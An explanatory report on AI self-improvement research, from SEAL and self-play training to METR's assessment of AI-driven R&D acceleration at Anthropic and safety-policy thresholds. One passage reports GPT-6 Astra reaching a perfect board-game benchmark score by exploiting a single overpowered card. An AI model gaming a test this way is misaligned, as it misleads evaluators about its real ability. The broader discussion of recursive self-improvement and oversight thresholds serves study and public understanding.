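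Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on puzzles from ARC, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Here the self-edit specified which ready-made transformations, such as rotations, would create extra examples, how large to make each change to the weights, and how many times to go through the data. A one-billion-weight model solved none of the test puzzles when it only read the examples. When it updated its weights using settings it chose itself, it succeeded in 20% of attempts before being trained to choose them and 72.5% afterwards. The 72.5% is 29 successes in 40 attempts on eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

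The model controls only part of this process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that a system uses to change itself. In both studies, though, the model can write only training data and settings, which are then applied by a fixed procedure designed by people.

SEAL is also slow to train. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to fine-tune a model and then ask it questions. One round requires 750 of these tests, which take about six hours on two data-centre chips. Each test also needs questions with known answers, but a fact that a user mentions in conversation doesn't come with any. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in context, but they did not test this.

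### Why facts enter weights slowly

A model can use a fact after reading it once in its context, but getting the fact into its weights takes many repetitions, preferably in different words. Training on a sentence makes its words more likely to follow one another. It does little to help the model retrieve the fact when somebody asks about it differently. For example, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) showed that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" usually could not name A when asked who or what B was.

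Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies to estimate how many repetitions a model needs to store a fact in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024). Their models could store about two bits of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about one bit at 100 times. These figures describe models filled to capacity, so a large model with unused capacity may need fewer repetitions to store a single fact.

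Training a model on unfamiliar facts can also do harm. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) sorted questions by whether a model already knew the answers, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of the two kinds. The model learned the unfamiliar answers much more slowly than the familiar ones. Once it had learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it had previously answered correctly. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, but by then the model had not learned most of the new facts.

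The usual remedy is to rewrite the material many times. Zitong Yang and his colleagues tried this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) on a collection of books and articles with about 1.3 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. They had GPT-4 write about the relationships between the people, places and ideas in each text until they had 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount. Training an eight-billion-weight model on the result raised its score on questions about the collection from 39.5% to 56.2%, without the texts in its context. Training on the originals alone did not help. A larger model did the writing, so this was not strictly self-improvement, but it gives an idea of the cost. A company can more easily afford to generate this much text for a valuable archive than for every correction a user makes.

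New knowledge can also overwrite old knowledge. The same weights store many different things, so a change that stores one fact disturbs others, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and separately while the neocortex changes slowly. The article describes the loss in neural networks as sudden and complete. When Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a stream of passages and updated the model after each one, however, accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually, without a complete collapse. They had taken no steps to prevent forgetting, but the stream was only eight passages long.

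Later methods reduce the damage by changing fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues added a large bank of memory entries to a model and updated only the entries it used more for the new facts than for ordinary text. Learning a set of new facts this way lowered the model's score on an older question set by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary fine-tuning and 71% for LoRA on the same facts.

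### Practice without human data

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained a model to reason without giving it any problems written by people. The model both proposes and solves the problems. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a code interpreter runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees part of this and has to supply the missing output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several examples. The interpreter checks the answer, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

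The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it earns nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. For example, the proposer earns 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right a quarter of the time. This keeps the problems hard but solvable, and they become harder as the solver improves.

Zhao and colleagues started from a single trivial program and raised the average score of a seven-billion-weight coding model on standard programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had practised only on code. Larger models gained more. A three-billion-weight version improved by 5.7 points and a fourteen-billion-weight version by 13.2.

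*R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a model and no interpreter. One copy writes mathematics questions, and the other answers each question several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The copy that writes the questions gets the highest reward when about half of the answers match the most common one, since this suggests that the question is at the edge of the other copy's ability.

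The table below shows scores by round for R-Zero and for four of SEAL's instructions. The two systems were scored on different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| System | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, four-billion-weight model | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| SEAL, listing what follows from the passage | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 | – |
| SEAL, writing questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 | – |
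| SEAL, writing a long list | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 | – |
| SEAL, rewriting the passage | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 | – |

R-Zero gained 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first round. Results with SEAL's two weaker instructions were still improving steadily in the second round, but results with the two stronger ones had almost stopped improving. Zweiger and colleagues also report diminishing returns in further rounds with their main instruction.

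Huang and colleagues found one likely cause of the slowdown in R-Zero. They compared the majority answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-4o, and found that the share that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. As the questions got harder, the system was increasingly training on wrong answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that unguided systems of this kind often level off quickly or get worse, and that a small amount of human-labelled data improves the results.

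A reliable automatic check may not be enough either. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a field must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task in a simulator that resets each time. Programming meets this condition. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, but online shopping is not grindable because a shop will block a thousand agents that keep trying its checkout. Engineers have to build imitation websites for the agents to practise on, which takes a lot of work.

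### The gap between producing and checking an answer

A model can teach itself something only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. When it checks its work, it notices 40 of its 60 mistakes, such as a solution that does not satisfy the equation. It accepts the other 20 because they come from a misconception that also affects its checking.

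The model discards the 40 mistakes it noticed and keeps 60 answers, 40 of which (67%) are right. If training makes it answer like the set it kept, its accuracy rises from 40% to 67% without outside help. In the next round, all of its remaining mistakes come from the misconception, so every answer passes the check and the model has nothing left to learn from. Mistakes caused by the misconception have grown from 20% of answers to 33%, because the training treated them as correct.

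*Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) calls the difference between the two accuracies the generation-verification gap. In the example, the gap is 27 points in the first round and zero in the second. Song and colleagues measured it by having models of many sizes score their own answers, then calculating how much better the answers would be if each model kept only those it rated highly. When they repeated the process, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied.

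On factual questions, they found almost no gap between a model's ability to produce a correct answer and its ability to recognise one. A model that does not know when a minor politician was born usually cannot pick out the correct date either. A model therefore cannot learn new facts through practice alone and needs an outside source, as SEAL does.

Song and colleagues also found that, with some checking methods, the gap relative to a model's room for improvement grows with the computing power used in its original training. Larger models could therefore gain more from self-improvement than the small models in most published experiments. This supports the idea that self-improvement gets easier as models get better, although the gap still closed after a few rounds.

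An outside check removes much of this limit. The model's misconceptions do not affect a code interpreter's results, so *Absolute Zero* can keep producing useful training data as long as the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Computer-verifiable mathematical proofs offer the same advantage. The limit remains in fields where the only available judge is the same model or another one.

### Does training on its own output ruin a model?

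In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Each generation was worse at predicting real text, and some of the later output was nonsense.

Rare subjects disappear first. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a subject, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model that trains only on that sample has no data on the subject, and neither does any model after it. Small errors also accumulate, because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes.

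The result depends heavily on throwing away the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of it in each generation, the decline was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to all the earlier data instead of replacing that data, and this prevented the collapse in their experiments with language models.

They also explained the difference mathematically for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation replaces the data, the error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, the first generation contributes the full error, the second at most a quarter of it, the third at most a ninth, and so on. The total can never exceed

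1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original error, however many generations follow.

Model collapse is therefore a weak objection to self-improvement in general, since a developer has good reason to keep the original data. SEAL, for example, trains on the original passage as well as on the model's statements. Systems that practise on problems they set themselves also differ from Shumailov's chain of models because they select what to keep. An outside check, such as a code interpreter, also adds information that the model did not have. The objection is stronger for a system like R-Zero, which grades its own answers and had more wrong answers in its training data each round.

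### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Reinforcement learning clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that it mostly does not. The paper counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, a measure called pass@k. The trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when both had hundreds.

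Suppose the original model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>256</sup>, or 92%. Training might make the model nearly perfect on problems it used to solve half the time, but also make it stop trying the unusual approach that occasionally worked on the hard one. The trained model then scores higher than the original when each gets one attempt per problem, but lower when each gets 256. On this view, training makes good answers more frequent but does not create them. Andrew Zhao, the lead author of *Absolute Zero*, also co-wrote this critique.

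Wen and colleagues objected to the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), arguing that over hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead over the base models even with many attempts.

Longer training may also change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on every attempt. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the original model was weakest. In areas the original model already handled well, the results were closer to those of Yue and colleagues.

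*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used a more controlled test. The researchers taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two. Supervised training on the same kind of problem did not have this effect. Because the operations were invented, the model could not have learned the combinations from its original training data.

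These results are compatible. A model has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning has anything to reward, so training cannot easily teach it a skill it lacks entirely. But training can combine existing skills into new ones, and many useful abilities are such combinations. Greater reliability is also valuable in itself, since a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has little practical use unless something can identify the successful attempts.

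### Learning on the job in 2026

In the experiments above, researchers collect or generate data, train a model and then test it. A person learns while working, and researchers call the equivalent in AI continual learning: lasting improvement from experience, without losing earlier skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses it in one formula:

(θ<sub>n+1</sub>, s<sub>n+1</sub>) = U<sub>n</sub>(θ<sub>n</sub>, s<sub>n</sub>, e<sub>n</sub>).

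Here θ is the weights, s is what the scaffold has saved (such as notes and instructions), e is new experience, and U is the procedure that learns from e. A system can improve by changing θ, s or both.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes freezing a model's weights before putting it to use as the standard practice. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) also starts from frozen models, and turns each piece of feedback into a written rule that the agent can look up.

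Some laboratory methods update a model's weights during use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon and colleagues let a model keep training on a long document as it reads, so that it stores the content in some of its weights and does not have to look back over the whole text. This was faster than the usual method for very long documents. However, the changes are meant for that document, and keeping them for the next task would bring back the problem of forgetting.

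Several benchmarks now measure how much systems learn from experience, and they need to separate learning from the skill a model already had. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this by running each system twice on the same series of tasks, once with its earlier experience available and once without. They report the improvement as a share of the room available:

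gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. In one of the six sets of tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. It scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

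The best system, with a gain of 25.4%, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of earlier tasks in its context and no special memory. Agents often drew conclusions too early and kept to them even when feedback showed they were wrong. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but the results in their table are less clear. With GPT-5.4, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2% and plain context gained 20.1%, at almost the same cost. Two other memory methods gained less than 9% with that model.

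*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found even less learning. Agents played the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex and fairly obscure card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. They had the rules and a list of all the cards, and the researchers encouraged them to take notes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the agents could use the earlier ones to experiment.

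Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games and stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that one experienced human player had achieved. They tried few of the available decks of cards and kept making the same tactical mistakes. With a written strategy guide, they achieved only two to three and a half more objectives, although Epoch AI later reported a larger effect with a more detailed guide.

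In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had overtaken that result, reaching a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. The July result is therefore a poor guide to what current models can score. It is less clear whether Astra's success is evidence of learning, since a model could spot such a card by reading the list as well as by playing.

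*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on 120 series of five office assignments in 89 professional roles, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the coding agent Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. These scores mix learning with general ability, because an agent that fails an early assignment never reaches the later ones that depend on experience. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points, but this gain reflects the ability to correct a piece of work, not necessarily the ability to do the next one better. *The Agent’s First Day* (2026), which puts agents in the position of a new employee, also found them weak at exploring and at learning as they worked.

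None of the systems in *Continual Learning Bench* or *Continual Learning Exam* changed its weights. The results show how far agents get with context and saved notes, but not whether updating the weights would work better. Even a system that did well would not necessarily be improving recursively, because *Continual Learning Exam* reserves that term for lasting changes to the learning procedure itself (U in the formula).

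*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out an argument that updating the weights may be unnecessary. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model whose context could hold six months of work might learn the job without any change to its weights. Plain context performed well in *Continual Learning Bench*, which gives this argument some support. But the best system there still missed about three quarters of the possible improvement over only tens of tasks, and agents held on to mistaken conclusions even when they had all the information available.

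Predictions about continual learning have differed widely. *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regarded its absence as a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The public benchmarks did not show such a solution by October 2026, though a company could have made unreleased progress.

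Companies also have a safety reason to be cautious about letting a model's weights change after release. They test models for dangerous capabilities beforehand, and Epoch AI points out that these tests would be less informative for a system that could acquire such capabilities later.

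## Is AI speeding up the development of its successors?

Anthropic appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as it was in 2024 and most of 2025, and AI probably accounts for most of the difference. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published this estimate on 5 November 2026 after studying the company's internal data for eleven weeks. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication, so outsiders cannot properly check the result. The estimate describes people working with AI, and no company has shown that an AI system can design and train its own successor without people.

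### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Researchers need only a few days and a few hundred tasks to test an agent that edits its own scaffold. To find out whether AI speeds up development of the next model, they have to measure the pace of a whole company, which holds most of the data itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed attempt by outsiders to do this with a leading developer's cooperation.

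METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in as much time as about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcounts, records of how much its staff used AI, and its own analyses. The METR staff also interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free for the work.

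The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the company's acceleration. They knew the data better than anyone, but relying on them made the assessment less independent than if METR had collected the data itself.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one number, even when different models have taken different tests. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

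score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a stronger model should score more. A computer looks for the model abilities, the benchmark difficulties and the rates at which scores rise with ability that together best reproduce all the known scores. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can keep rising after the best models have reached the top of the old benchmark.

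METR compared how fast the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year.

METR's overall judgement also took the interviews and internal data into account. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise them, and that the team still disagreed on important points. Across that range, a year would bring between about sixteen months of progress at the earlier rate, which an outsider might not notice, and three years' worth.

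### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The confidence interval covers only the random scatter of scores around the trend, but the choice of analysis matters more. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable analyses, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

One of these choices is where to split the trend. Anthropic has finished only a handful of models since October 2025, so moving the split by a few months puts some of them on the other side and can change both rates. The split is also easier to justify if the analyst has a reason for the date before looking at the data, because someone who looks for a bend in scattered points will often find one.

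The result also depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. Anthropic had put its own acceleration at 1.7 in the system card (technical report) for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

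The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of the public models alone could show a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. A jump puts a company permanently ahead of its old trend but does not make later progress any faster. He thinks this reading fails once the unreleased models are included, though nobody outside Anthropic and METR can test those models.

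An unusually low earlier rate would also exaggerate the acceleration. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow or that the company's early scores may be too low. In the example above, if the true earlier rate was 12 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', which could explain the gap.

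The index relies on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and METR limits its conclusion to such "well-specified tasks". A model could improve twice as fast at these while improving at the old rate at work with vague goals and no marking scheme. Companies also have the best training data for tasks that are easy to check, as the experiments with practice and code interpreters suggest, so this kind of index would probably rise faster than general usefulness.

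METR also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and growth in the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low. There is strong evidence of some acceleration, but not enough to establish a precise doubling.

### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

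METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which the company could remove any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on removed material. METR reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

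Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in the response reprinted by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, worsening the risks METR is concerned about. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

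The argument is partly reasonable. If Anthropic has found a way to make its researchers twice as productive, publishing the method would probably spread it. But this is a better reason to withhold methods than results, and the public cannot tell how much of the removed material was methods and how much was results. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy.

Thezvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR's own description gives less support for this, because METR says that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. A reader who trusts METR has good reason to believe that Anthropic is accelerating, but cannot use the hidden evidence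 to narrow the range of 1.3 to 3.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Each further step in capability tends to need several times as much compute as the last, so a company that quadruples its training compute every year might gain the same number of index points from it each year. Growth at that rate would explain the old pace, but compute would have to grow much faster than before to explain a doubling of that pace. METR looked for such faster growth in Anthropic's records and did not find it.

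Excluding compute, METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. It stresses that this estimate is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI's share appears to have grown since then.

An earlier acceleration shows why the cause is hard to identify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress. On all three, the best fit was a separate, steeper trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several things changed within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer. An acceleration caused by a new training method looks the same on an index as one caused by AI doing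 research.

The 80% figure gives a rough estimate of AI's effect. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, and additional use of AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without it would be 1.2. Anthropic would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2) as it would be with only the AI help that staff had in 2024 and 2025. The speed-up would be somewhat larger compared with having no AI at all.

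Employees told METR that research at Anthropic is faster mainly because people use AI as an assistant, not because AI contributes fully autonomously. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. McCandlish summarised its position by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The staff's estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, those using the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

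### From one kernel to a quarter of the research

More direct evidence comes from AI systems that have improved something companies use to build models. The first well-documented example was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It works much like the scaffold experiments, except that Google's Gemini models rewrite other programs instead of the agent's own code.

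AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program that runs one basic operation on a chip, by 23% on average. Google used the kernel to train Gemini, and total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also produced a program for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

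In 2025, Gemini therefore helped make its successor slightly cheaper to train. The 1% cut in training time saved a lot of money at Google's scale, but a cut that small does not change the pace of AI progress. The work also suited the method unusually well, because a computer can time a program exactly.

Anthropic measures a similar skill with a standard task in which Claude must speed up working code that trains a small language model, without breaking it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with a 2025 model to about 52 times with a 2026 model. This shows great progress at optimising code, but it does not mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster, because its engineers have spent years optimising the real training code and have already made the easy improvements that the test code still allows.

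Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges into its products and systems has risen just as steeply, from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. But code also takes less work to produce now, so people ask for code they would once have done without. If engineers have a model write ten small tools for each important program they write themselves, the model writes over 90% of the programs, even though the important work takes as long as before.

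In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a more relevant measure, an estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading research involves more than writing code, so a rise this fast would be important if it is real. However, Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a newer model might apply a looser definition of leading. Nobody outside the company has repeated the estimate.

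All these measures are rising quickly, which fits METR's finding that AI's contribution has grown, but none of them directly measures how much sooner the next model arrives.

### Anthropic's changing account of its own speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which gives the company a formal reason to measure how much AI speeds up its own work. In its reports, Anthropic has judged this mainly by asking whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

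In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the company was below the threshold. The report relied partly on a survey of staff who used Anthropic's latest model, but the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. The report also did not account for the possibility that research could speed up a great deal well before AI automated all of it.

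The next risk report came out in August and covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Benzinga (2026), it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to reach their upper limit and no longer captured further improvement. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos 5 had scored 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%.

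*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the August report as less definite. Its central estimate was an acceleration factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

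In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with its main assessment, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. It wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a line quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

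The published estimates from the second half of 2026 are close together, even though they led to different conclusions about the threshold:

| Source | Estimated speed-up | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 | Not yet twice as fast |
| The same report, private version | Just below 2 | Above 2 is plausible |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 | No sustained doubling |
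| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | – |
| METR, November | 1.9 on the index; about 2 overall | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. The August report compares Anthropic's pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compares the pace in late 2026 with that of 2024 and 2025. METR's comparison therefore includes the contributions of people, ideas and chips, which the August report leaves out, but it excludes the AI help that staff already had in the earlier period. A company could exceed a factor of two on one measure and not the other, so when a result is this close to two, the choice of measure matters as much as the data.

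Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. She did not present this as METR's finding. Within days, Anthropic changed its position and amended its share-offering documents to declare the threshold met, based on models it expected to develop. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the amendment on 10 November, the day after it released Claude Mythos 5.2.

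The declaration is therefore partly a forecast and adds little evidence about how fast Anthropic was moving in October. It does show that the company no longer considered it safe to plan on staying below a doubling.

Anthropic also had conflicting incentives. The public offering was meant to raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and existing shareholders, and business partners were to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the original filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan. With that plan, Anthropic benefits if investors believe that AI is already speeding up its work, but under its safety policy, admitting a dramatic acceleration invites stricter scrutiny. The agreement between Anthropic's estimates and METR's is more informative than either the early denials or the later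 declaration.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei published an essay saying that AI cannot yet build its successor alone. This is compatible with the declaration, because AI could double researchers' pace even if it could achieve nothing useful without them.

### When people misjudge their own speed-up

The most important reason to distrust the staff polls is a trial by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI for each one.

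The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

The trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Waiting for a model to write something may feel easier than writing it, and people may mistake the saved effort for saved time. But the trial was small, and it tested early-2025 models on work where experts already knew the code and needed little help, so it does not show that AI slows down Anthropic's researchers in late 2026.

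METR repeated the experiment with newer models and more programmers, and described the results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed about 4% less time, and that interval also included zero.

These estimates are probably too low. Many programmers had become so used to AI that they declined to take part, or avoided submitting tasks they would not want to do without it, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI than a year earlier, but that the method no longer gave a reliable figure.

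Random assignment is the best way to measure what AI contributes, but it stopped working well at about the time the contribution seems to have become large. The estimates for Anthropic have no randomly assigned control group working without Claude.

### Research that experts would accept

The evidence that AI can do research by itself is weaker. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

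OpenAI judged the result by its own measurements. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people still stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. An agent that needs help half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work. But if each task had an independent 50% chance of needing no help, an agent would complete a chain of ten without help only about once in 1,000 attempts.

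Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the research question from a paper that human researchers have written but not yet published, so it cannot have seen the answer. It then has to plan the study, run the experiments and write its own paper, and the human researchers judge the result.

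Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 completed all the engineering for two such questions, but the authors rejected both papers. The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. The agents could build and run the experiments, which until recently would have been the hard part, but could not turn them into research that specialists would accept.

The test included only two projects, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge a rival answer harshly. The models were also weaker than those Anthropic was using internally by October. Still, the test covers the parts of research that the index leaves out. The agent has no score to maximise and must decide for itself which experiment would be convincing and when a result is too weak to report.

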